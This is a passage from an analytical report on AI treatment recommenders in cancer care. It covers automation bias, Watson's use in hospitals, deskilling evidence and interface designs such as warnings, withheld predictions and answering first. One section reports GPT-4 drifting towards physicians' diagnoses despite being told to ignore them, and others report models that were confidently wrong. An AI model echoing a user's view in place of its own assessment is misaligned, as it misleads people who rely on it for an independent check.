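### A smaller gap on average, a larger one when the system is wrong

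A worked example shows what averages can hide. The earlier formula gave the change in a doctor's accuracy when she uses a recommender. Adding her unaided accuracy gives

aided accuracy = *p*[1 − (1 − *a*)*w*] + (1 − *p*)*ar*

As before, *p* is her accuracy alone, *a* is the recommender's accuracy, and *r* and *w* are the rates at which she switches to right and to wrong advice. The first term counts the patients she would have got right alone, except those for whom bad advice changes her mind. The second counts the patients she would have got wrong alone but gets right because good advice changes her mind.

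Suppose the recommender is right for 88% of patients. Working alone, a non-specialist is right for 70% and a specialist for 90%. The non-specialist accepts most advice, right or wrong, while the specialist accepts less of it, particularly when it is wrong. The rates below are invented, but the non-specialists in Hackensack dropped at least 81% of the choices Watson advised against, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions much better than the inexperienced ones.

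| | Non-specialist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the recommender | 70% | 90% |
| Switches to right advice | 90% | 50% |
| Switches to wrong advice | 80% | 20% |
| Right with the recommender | 87% | 92% |
| Right when the recommender is right | 97% | 95% |
| Right when the recommender is wrong | 14% | 72% |

The gap between the two doctors falls from 20 points to 5. A hospital manager who saw only the averages would be right to be pleased, and so would most of the non-specialist's patients. When the recommender is right, the non-specialist does slightly better than the specialist, who sometimes overrules it without good reason.

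The gap widens for the 120 out of 1,000 patients whom the recommender gets wrong. Alone, the non-specialist would choose correctly for 84 of them and the specialist for 108. With the recommender, the non-specialist chooses correctly for about 17 and the specialist for 86. The difference between them rises from 20 percentage points to 58.

By the earlier reasoning, much of her deference is sensible, and she makes 170 fewer mistakes per 1,000 patients than she did alone. But she now shares about 100 of her remaining 130 mistakes with the recommender, and neither is likely to catch them.

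These figures are for a doctor and a recommender that err independently. Suppose instead that both are wrong on the same 8% of patients, as in the earlier example of shared errors. The non-specialist's average accuracy with the recommender falls only from 87.0% to 86.6%. But she is now right for only about 7% of the patients whom the recommender gets wrong, half as many as before. A study that reported only her average accuracy would probably not show this drop.

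The benefit also depends heavily on how often the recommender is right. If it were right for only 60% of patients and both doctors behaved as before, the non-specialist's accuracy would fall to 64%, below what she managed alone. The specialist's would drop to 86%, leaving a gap of 22 points, wider than without the recommender. The non-specialist does as well with the recommender as without it when it is right for about 67% of patients.

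A recommender could fall short of that threshold. Assuming every identical pair was acceptable, the Bangkok panel's verdicts imply that about 71% of Watson's green options for breast cancer were acceptable. This figure is not strictly comparable with the threshold, because an option can be acceptable to a panel without being the one right answer. Still, the two numbers suggest that a hospital should know how accurate a recommender is for patients like its own before giving it to doctors who will follow it.

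### Hospitals that leaned on Watson

If a doctor always follows the advice, *r* and *w* in the formula are both 1, and her accuracy equals the recommender's, regardless of her own skill.

UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital employed no oncologists, and its generalists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to a STAT investigation reprinted in Scientific American. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad in Bangkok, said that patients at UB Songdo now benefited from top-level expertise instead of relying on doctors with little or no cancer training, and called this the kind of thing that IBM was dreaming about.

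Chen may well have been right that the patients were better off. A generalist with no cancer training could be wrong so often that even mediocre advice would help, and no tumour board was available to give better advice. But the rate at which doctors followed the recommender, near 100%, measures how much they relied on it, and would be the same if a quarter of its recommendations were bad. Chen was also not neutral, because his company was the majority owner of the Mongolian hospital.

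In this setting, decision support turns most easily into decision substitution, as Janhonen and colleagues use the term. The generalists still signed the prescriptions, but it is doubtful that they could have judged a regimen well enough for the decision to be their own.

Gil Medical Center in South Korea had plenty of specialists, so Watson was supposed to narrow the gap between junior and senior doctors instead. Patients sat in a room with five doctors and a large screen showing Watson's recommendations. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, told STAT that junior doctors could now point to data that might prove senior doctors wrong, such as the survival rate beside a recommended treatment. He thought a senior doctor would find it humiliating to keep pushing for a different treatment.

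No junior doctor is quoted, and the head of a programme may see fewer of its awkward moments than junior doctors do. The hospital's own results also do not fit his account well. In the stomach cancer study from Gil by Choi and colleagues, most patients received something other than Watson's green option, so senior doctors evidently kept choosing other treatments.

If Lee was right about the humiliation, it could do harm as well as good. A junior doctor who cites a sound trial against an old habit improves the decision, but citing a survival rate from patients unlike the one in the room makes it harder for a senior colleague to defend the right choice. Kang's taxane recommendation, for example, would have looked impressive on a large screen even though the study it cited was of the wrong group of patients.

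### The missing outcomes

None of the studies described here shows that patients treated by non-specialists with a recommender live longer, relapse less often or suffer fewer side effects. The doctors in Hackensack judged written cases, and their answers did not affect anyone's treatment. Cota's database contained treatments and outcomes for 14,917 breast cancer patients, but McNamara and colleagues used it to compare treatment choices. Comparing survival would have raised the same difficulty as in Qingdao, where the patients who received other treatments were sicker to begin with.

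Cui and colleagues calculate that median survival would be 51 months if patients received the model's recommended treatment, compared with 29 or 32 months under two standard staging systems. For each patient who had not received the recommended treatment, they used the survival time of a patient who had. But surgeons tend to operate on patients who are fit enough for surgery, so if the model recommends surgery for a frail patient, the calculation gives her the survival time of a stronger one. The researchers say that the result is illustrative and does not show cause and effect.

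Yan and colleagues likewise did not measure patient outcomes or how long physicians would take to decide in a real emergency room. They also excluded patients with incomplete records and those who refused treatment, though a small hospital sees such patients every week.

A convincing trial would randomly assign hospitals without a breast cancer specialist to use either a recommender or an ordinary guideline with access to a colleague by phone. Independent specialists could review the treatments without knowing which hospitals used the recommender. They would need to report separately on the patients for whom the recommender was wrong, because the overall average could look excellent even if those patients were treated badly. Relapse and survival would take years to measure, but admissions for side effects would show up within months. Almost as soon as treatment began, the researchers could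 count patients who received a drug despite a contraindication in their records.

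## What does a cancer specialist contribute that a recommendation does not?

A recommender helps choose a treatment, but a specialist also judges whether the information behind the choice is right and manages the treatment for months afterwards. When a tumour board in Pakistan replaced surgeons' plans, the main reason was always a different assessment of the patient or the test results, which a recommender takes as given. There is some evidence, from colonoscopy and the accounts of radiotherapy staff, that doctors who use AI regularly get worse at working without it, but no study has measured this effect in doctors who choose cancer drugs.

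### One patient from referral to follow-up

The 61-year-old woman with breast cancer and a weak heart needs many decisions besides the choice of chemotherapy:

| Step | What a specialist does | What a typical recommender does |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology | Checks that the report is complete, and asks for a doubtful test to be repeated | Takes the result as given |
| Staging | Decides which scans she needs and what an unclear spot means | Takes the stage as given |
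| Missing information | Finds the old heart ultrasound and orders a new one | May flag an empty field |
| Fitness and wishes | Examines her and asks what matters to her | Uses whatever someone enters |
| Choice of treatment | Compares the regimens that suit her | Ranks regimens |
| Doses | Adjusts them to her blood counts and side effects | May give the standard dose |
| Side effects | Decides whether to treat them, delay the next cycle or stop | Usually nothing |
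| Relapse | Suspects it and orders the right test | Ranks new treatments once someone enters the relapse |

Errors in the early steps are hard to see later. For example, the pathology report records whether the tumour carries HER2, the protein that trastuzumab targets. If the test was borderline and somebody entered "negative", the program will leave trastuzumab off its list, and the list will still look sensible. A specialist may ask for a second test before choosing a treatment, as the board did when it repeated the kidney test that had led Watson to rule out a drug combination.

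The steps also depend on each other. A breast cancer specialist looks for a heart scan because she is already considering doxorubicin and knows it can damage the heart. The oncologist who usually treats bowel and lung cancer has less reason to look until she sees the recommendation. If she then finds the scan, she still has to judge how weak a heart is too weak for the drug, and how much protection against relapse her patient would lose with another regimen.

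Patients with the same disease can reasonably choose differently. NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, an essay by a doctor who studies such decisions, gives the hypothetical example of two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Surgery or radiation could leave either of them with incontinence or sexual problems. The usual alternative, monitoring the tumour and treating it if it grows, suits a man who dreads those side effects better than one who would constantly worry about the cancer. The woman with breast cancer may face a similar choice, because paclitaxel can numb the fingers, which might matter much more to her if she plays the piano. A program can account for this preference only if somebody asks her about it and enters the answer.

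Once treatment starts, the doctor has to interpret what happens. If the patient's fingers go numb after the third cycle, the doctor has to decide whether to lower the dose, change the drug or carry on. If the patient's back starts to hurt a year later, it may be a strain, or the cancer may have spread to the spine. An LLM can help with more of these steps than Watson did because a doctor can ask it about such symptoms, but the doctor first has to notice them and think they are worth asking about.

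An example with invented numbers shows how much the other steps can matter. Suppose a non-specialist handles each of the seven steps other than the choice of treatment properly for 95% of patients, a specialist does so for 99%, and errors at different steps are independent. In the earlier example, a recommender raised the non-specialist's accuracy in choosing treatment from 70% to 87%, and the specialist's from 90% to 92%. The share of patients for whom every step goes right would then rise from 49% to 61% for the non-specialist and from 84% to 86% for the specialist. The gap in choosing treatment falls from 20 percentage points to 5, but the gap over the whole course of care falls only from 35 to 25. Many errors are minor, and colleagues correct others, so the real gap may be smaller.

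### What Kang had to know

Watson recommended a taxane for a patient of Taewoo Kang, of Pusan National University Hospital, and cited a study of patients with cancer in their lymph nodes. Kang's patient had no cancer in the lymph nodes. A doctor needs several pieces of knowledge to notice this mismatch.

He had to know his patient's nodal status and look up which patients the study had enrolled, because the headline result would not have included that information. Any careful doctor could do this. It is harder to know that a difference in nodal status matters. Trial patients differ from the patient in the clinic in many ways, such as age, country and year of treatment, and a doctor who rejected every study with a difference would have no studies left to use.

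Spread to the lymph nodes matters because it makes relapse more likely, so an extra drug can prevent more relapses. Suppose a taxane cuts the risk of relapse by a fifth, whether or not the nodes are affected. If 30% of patients with affected nodes would otherwise relapse, the drug prevents six relapses per 100 patients. If only 10% of patients without affected nodes would relapse, it prevents two. Doctors would have to treat about 17 patients with affected nodes to prevent one relapse, or 50 patients without them, and every patient treated would risk nerve damage. So even if the study is sound and the drug reduces risk by the same proportion in both groups, the treatment may not be worth it for Kang's patient.

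The recommendation could still have been right despite the mismatch. A large or aggressive tumour can make relapse likely even when no lymph nodes are affected, and doctors in New York may use taxanes more readily than doctors in Korea. Scientific American reports that Watson could not explain its choice, whereas a colleague could have explained it briefly.

The regimen in the opening example also contains a taxane, paclitaxel, so the non-specialist would need to check the patient's lymph nodes as well as her heart. Kang became suspicious because he would not normally use the drug for such a patient. A doctor who does not usually treat breast cancer would have no usual practice to compare the recommendation with.

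### What caseload adds

Hospitals that often perform a difficult cancer operation, such as removing part of the pancreas, generally have lower death rates after it than hospitals that seldom do. Deaths soon after surgery depend partly on which patients the surgeon agrees to operate on, but also on how well the operation goes and how quickly staff recognise a leak or an infection. A program that correctly recommends surgery does not improve the operation itself or help staff recognise these complications sooner.

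Such comparisons do not prove that practice alone makes the difference. Patients who can travel to a large centre may be fitter or richer than those who can't, and a hospital with better surgeons may attract more patients. Survival rates are also hard to compare fairly when hospital records omit cancer stage. *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (2026), an evaluation of an AI system for planning cancer treatment, cites work on this problem. The evidence that caseload matters is also clearer for surgery than for chemotherapy, where harm from an inexperienced doctor may be slower and harder to trace.

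### What a tumour board changes

A surgeon who takes a patient to a tumour board usually already has a plan, so researchers can measure how the discussion changes it. Qureshi, Abbasi and colleagues measured this for 216 patients at a public hospital in Karachi in *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons’ Initial Recommendations to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board* (2025). Just over half of the patients had oesophageal cancer, and the surgical unit specialised in the upper digestive tract.

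| Outcome of the discussion | Patients |
|---|---|
| The board kept the surgeons' plan | 79 (36.6%) |
| The board added something to it | 83 (38.4%) |
| The board replaced it | 54 (25.0%) |

The board changed 25% of the plans, or 63% if additions such as chemotherapy before surgery count as changes. In all but five cases (97.7%), it agreed with the surgeons about whether to aim for a cure. As with concordance, the rate of agreement depends heavily on what researchers count as a match.

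Qureshi and colleagues also recorded the main reason for each of the 54 replacements. It was the staging on scans in 25 cases, the patient's fitness for surgery in 12, the tissue findings in nine, and the clinical assessment in eight. If the surgeons had typed their own reading of these cases into a recommender, it might have recommended a treatment suited to the wrong stage, or an operation the patient was too frail to have.

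The reasons for the 83 additions might be different, but the study does not report them. A surgeon may leave out chemotherapy because she knows less about it than the oncologist, and a recommender could well have reminded her. The study also does not show that the board's plans were better. The surgeons sat on the board, the hospital carried out every plan the board agreed on, and the researchers did not track survival. They also excluded patients with incomplete records, whose discussions might have gone quite differently.

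Qureshi and colleagues cite research in which patients whose cases went to three or more tumour board meetings survived longer. This comparison can overstate the boards' effect on survival, because a patient has to live long enough to have a third meeting. It would favour frequent discussion even if discussion did nothing.

Boards also lack time to discuss every patient. S. P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India told STAT that for every case his board discussed, there were five it could not. A recommender might help those five patients, who would otherwise get one doctor's plan. But it would not provide the second look at scans and tissue that accounted for most of the replaced plans in Karachi.

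### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A doctor who relies on AI may also lose some of the skill she began with. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, they used it for some patients and not for others.

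The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

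The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). He said the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, and a heavier workload could also have made doctors less thorough.

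The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason to doubt that deskilling explains the whole fall. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI of this kind raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the AI in Poland helped at all, something else had probably lowered detection, such as a different mix of patients or more hurried examinations. Deskilling could still explain part of the fall, because doctors who have become less attentive may also find fewer adenomas with AI.

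Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign of a real change in behaviour. They were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre whose rate was high by luck for three months would tend to have a lower rate in the next three, whether or not it used AI.

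Doctors can also find less without having lost any ability. They may have become complacent, looking less carefully because they are used to a program that points things out. In a published reply to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite Lyell and Coiera's review of automation bias. In the eye-tracking experiment described earlier, breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI was on but failed to mark them, and one reading session is too short for them to have lost their skill.

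A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

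| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may be temporary, because doctors there were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. This seems plausible, and Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both studies, is well placed to compare them. But a temporary effect still matters in a hospital that keeps using AI, because the doctor has to find whatever the AI misses.

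The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. And the trial did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to overlook.

### Radiotherapy staff who doubted their instincts

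In 2026 the press reported that oncologists had begun to second-guess themselves after using AI. The Business Times' *The 10-minute AI lobotomy is here* describes physicians who produced treatment plans faster with AI but soon doubted their own instincts. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is probably the study behind these reports, since it closely fits the description.

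Ehsan and colleagues spent a year with 42 people at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI for planning radiotherapy. The participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, who work out how to aim radiation at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue. The software drafts a plan for delivering the dose but does not decide whether a patient should have radiotherapy, so it is not a treatment recommender in the sense used here.

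Planning became about 15% faster, and the plans were slightly better. But a radiation oncologist with 16 years' experience told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." He sensed less often that something was off in a complex plan. One dosimetrist, who used to draft three or four plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without the AI.

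These are credible reports from people who know their work well, but they are weak evidence of how much skill anyone lost. In an informal workshop exercise, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without the AI, and the dosimetrists took longer than they used to. But nobody had timed them on comparable plans before the software arrived, and there was no comparison group. Many of the staff had also distrusted AI from the start, which may have made them quicker to notice a decline or to imagine one.

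Doubting oneself is also not always a loss. One physicist said he sometimes doubted himself even when he disagreed with the AI, and he may have been right to if the AI was usually better. But he also said he had "unlearned" some planning techniques he used to know by heart. That is a loss even if his plans remain good, because he may need those techniques when the software fails.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

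Deskilling can only happen to doctors and staff who already have a skill, as the Polish endoscopists and the senior radiotherapy staff did. A young doctor who has always worked with AI may never learn to work without it. A before-and-after study would not detect this, because the doctor's skill would not have declined.

The less experienced doctors in Norway come closest to a test. They found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI and 36.3% after they stopped using it, but almost none of this gain remained once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. On average, about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first phase and those in the last. Less experienced doctors might be expected to improve over that time, so perhaps the AI slowed their learning. Or perhaps they had little left to learn, as each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the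 trial. Only a comparison with a group that trained without AI could have shown which explanation was right. Some of the doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

Ehsan and colleagues raise the same concern about newer dosimetrists, who may rely on the software before they master planning by hand. They observed that less experienced staff sometimes had a false sense of security even in complex cases, but did not measure what those staff had failed to learn.

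Researchers have measured neither kind of harm in the choice of cancer drugs. A breast cancer specialist who uses a recommender might slowly lose the habit of working out a regimen herself, though she would still practise whenever she disagreed with it. An oncologist who mostly treats bowel and lung cancer has little skill in breast cancer to lose. She might learn a good deal from fifty cases if she reads the reasons for each recommendation and looks up the studies, but she may learn nothing about breast cancer if she only copies the regimen.

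Researchers could measure how a recommender affects trainee oncologists' skills by randomly assigning them to plan treatment with or without one for a year, then testing both groups without it. The test should include the work that comes before and after choosing a treatment, such as spotting a missing heart scan or deciding what to do when a patient's fingers go numb. It should also include some wrong recommendations, because a doctor who never learned to choose a regimen may struggle to recognise a bad one.

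## What helps doctors reject wrong advice without losing the right advice?

Researchers have tried adding colour-coded warnings, hiding predictions, changing the order of work and automatically checking a doctor's own plan. Most of these improved doctors' decisions on average, but few of the studies report separately how doctors responded to right and wrong advice. None of the studies tested whether doctors catch a cancer treatment recommender's mistakes.

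The separation matters because a measure that makes doctors distrust all advice also makes them reject good advice. For the non-specialist in the earlier example, right advice could correct up to 264 mistakes per 1,000 patients, and wrong advice could change up to 84 right answers to wrong ones. If a measure lowers her rate of switching to wrong advice by 10 percentage points, it prevents about eight mistakes. If it also lowers her rate of switching to right advice by 10 points, she misses about 26 corrections. She makes fewer mistakes overall only if her rate of switching to right advice falls by less than a third as much as her rate of switching to wrong advice.

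The specialist's figures in that example are 88 and 108. She gains slightly even if both rates fall by 10 points. A general warning that AI makes mistakes could therefore help a specialist and harm a non-specialist. These sums again treat all mistakes as equally harmful.

### Colour-coded warnings

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had already taken a course on LLMs. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half also saw two cues, ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and an accuracy rating for the specific recommendation, shown with a traffic light.

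Three LLMs from different companies supplied the rating. According to the trial's registration, each model gave a confidence score for the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three scores were 100%, and orange otherwise.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). According to Syfrah (2026), a website that lists trials, the best answer for the most likely diagnosis earned 18 points per case, while each supporting finding or next step earned at most one. The higher scores therefore probably reflect better diagnoses, not just longer answers. In the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, errors in the recommendations lowered scores by 14 percentage points. If errors lowered scores by a similar amount here, the cues recovered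 about half of the loss.

The average covers all six cases, however, so it doesn't show whether the cues also led physicians to reject good advice. If the cues didn't affect scores on the three cases with sound recommendations, they raised scores on the three with flawed recommendations by about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on the flawed recommendations and a loss of five on the sound ones would produce almost the same average. In a clinic where only 12% of recommendations were wrong, those effects would lower the average score by about two points. The trial also can't show which of the two cues helped. The traffic light could help physicians tell good advice from bad, while the general accuracy figure could only change how much they trusted the advice overall.

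Hospitals may find it hard to get a traffic light this good. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's text, so another model that produced the right diagnosis could detect the mismatch with the recommendation. A recommender's own mistakes may be harder for other models to detect, because models often fail on the same questions, as they did in the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues. One of the three models behind the traffic light was GPT-5.1, which is closely related to the model it was checking.

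Suppose a recommender is wrong for 120 of 1,000 patients, and the light turns red for 90% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. Doctors would see 108 correct warnings and 88 false alarms. If the checking models make the same mistake as the recommender in half of those 108 cases, they flag only 54 wrong recommendations. The other 66 get no red light, and doctors may check them less carefully than if there were no lights, as the medical students in the Australian prescribing experiment did when the software failed to flag a dangerous drug.

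Doctors can't safely use a model's confidence in its own answer to decide whether to trust it. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test on 200 cases in which several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. For some dangers, a simple rule might work better. For example, a recommender could mark doxorubicin red whenever nobody has entered a recent heart scan. This would warn the oncologist in the opening example without relying on a model to judge its own accuracy.

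### Withholding doubtful predictions

A system can hide a doubtful prediction and leave the decision to the doctor, instead of showing the prediction with a warning. Engineers call this selective prediction. They have mostly evaluated it with simulations, which assume that when a prediction is hidden, doctors decide as they would without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 US hospital clinicians. The patients had acute respiratory failure, as in the team's earlier experiment, where explaining the AI's predictions had helped little. The clinicians decided whether each patient needed antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could need any combination of these, or none.

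Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction and a few right ones. The results below cover only the diseases whose predictions were hidden from the second group.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
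|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions recovered five of the 12 points that clinicians lost when they saw them. It eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still failed to treat patients who needed it about as often as when they saw the predictions. The study's title says that selective prediction increases false negatives, which is true only in comparison with having no AI.

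Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the deferral message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. The predictions still shown may also have distracted them from the hidden ones. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the AI rates heart failure as likely but defers on pneumonia. The clinician has one good explanation for the breathlessness, and may prescribe a diuretic for the heart failure but forget the antibiotic for the pneumonia.

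Tiredness could have contributed, because the three cases without AI always came first. But tired clinicians would probably also have given more unnecessary treatment, and the clinicians in this study did not. A more serious limitation is that the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A system in real use would not have those diagnoses, so it would let some wrong predictions through and hide more of the right ones.

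Hiding the wrong predictions seems to have helped clinicians with less training most. Seeing those predictions lowered the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 18 points, and hiding them restored 13 of those points. Physicians lost 10 points and regained 2. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before regained all the accuracy they had lost, but they were also more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

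If a cancer recommender simply showed no recommendation, a non-specialist could similarly misunderstand this to mean that her patient needs no chemotherapy. She would also have to rely on her own judgement for a patient who may be difficult for her as well as for the program. It would probably be safer for the program to display the problem, such as a missing heart scan, and whom to ask.

### Advice that states its conditions

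*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lists possible treatments, what the doctor must find out before using each one, and what to do if the answer is unfavourable. In one case, a 68-year-old who needed continuous oxygen had a possible recurrence of lung cancer. The program ranked limited radiotherapy first, advised confirming the recurrence and testing whether the lungs could tolerate treatment, and gave palliative care as the fallback.

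The researchers gave 250 physicians nine difficult cases each, three without help, three with a searchable reference and three with the program. The reference and the program used the same store of medical knowledge. Twenty senior specialists had listed what a good plan for each case should contain. On a scale from 0 to 100, plans scored 53 without help, 61 with the reference and 66 with the program. The reference alone therefore produced more than half of the improvement seen with the program. The Watson study in Hackensack did not include this comparison.

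These scores measure how completely physicians wrote down the relevant options and conditions. The researchers planted no bad recommendations, so the scores don't show whether physicians would have caught one. Some of the researchers work for Medlinker, a medical technology company. Still, a non-specialist can check a stated condition. Even if she knows little about breast cancer, she can read "Doxorubicin, if a recent scan shows normal heart function" and know which report to look for.

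### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Doctors may defer less to an AI if they form their own view before seeing its recommendation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when an LLM's explanation came first.

More deference is harmful only when the advice is wrong. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two groups among 70 US physicians, one that saw GPT-4's analysis before answering and one that saw it afterwards. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to work with the physicians, who had an hour for up to six cases, the same cases as in the 2024 trial where GPT-4 brought little benefit. The second group wrote down their diagnoses, the evidence for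 and against each, and the next steps, and could revise these after seeing GPT-4's view. In both groups, GPT-4 could also produce a synthesis that compared the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticised each one.

Physicians scored 85% when GPT-4 went first and 82% when they went first, up from 75% before they saw its analysis. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would matter most to a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when GPT-4 went first.

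The trial's results do not mean that hospitals should show the AI's answer first. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, and the researchers planted no errors, so accepting its advice mostly helped physicians' scores. With a less accurate system, the same deference could lower them. Even in this trial, among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw GPT-4's view and rose in 52.

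The synthesis may not explain the improvement over the 2024 trial either. This time, physicians pasted the whole case into the program, so they did not have to work out what to ask. They were also more used to such tools, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

When the physician answered first, GPT-4's answers unexpectedly moved towards the physician's. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, but in only 3% when GPT-4 had. The researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answer, but it did not always do so. A physician may feel reassured when the model agrees with her, although it may only be repeating her opinion. A simple remedy might be for the software to send the model the case without the physician's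 answer and show her the result once she has finished, but Everett and colleagues did not test this.

### Committing to an answer first

A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is the best-known test outside medicine of making people think before they see advice. About 200 people recruited online used an AI's help to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Those who had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more from the designs than other people did.

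Doctors might also dislike such a requirement, and following it takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. Among those who followed the instructions, the difference was statistically significant, at about a minute and a half. At that rate, an oncologist with 20 patients a day would spend an extra half hour, probably some of it on decisions where she and the recommender would have agreed anyway.

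Answering before seeing the advice may also make a doctor stick with a mistake. In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists rated each image before seeing the AI's rating, and they rarely corrected their wrong answers. The general practitioners in Goddard's study also answered first, yet they often switched to wrong advice. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so the effect of answering first is unknown, but it does not guarantee that doctors will judge the advice well.

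Before seeing the recommendation, a non-specialist might do better to record the facts of the case than to choose a regimen. The program could ask her how well the patient's heart works, whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes, and which side effects the patient most wants to avoid. She can answer these questions without being a breast cancer specialist, and each answer could give her a reason to reject the recommendation. This proposal would need testing for both kinds of error, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice.

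### Alerts about likely errors

A program can also leave the decision to the doctor and interrupt only if it detects a likely mistake. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an LLM this way. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Njeri, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect. She said the child would otherwise have gone home. A specialist confirmed the defect.

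The tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic medical record. Whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviews the notes. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up signals a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can keep her decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These reductions imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Among patients reached by phone eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool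 said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, co-wrote it and selected the reviewing physicians.

A second study tested the same programme, so it is not independent confirmation from elsewhere. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial began in April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

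| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
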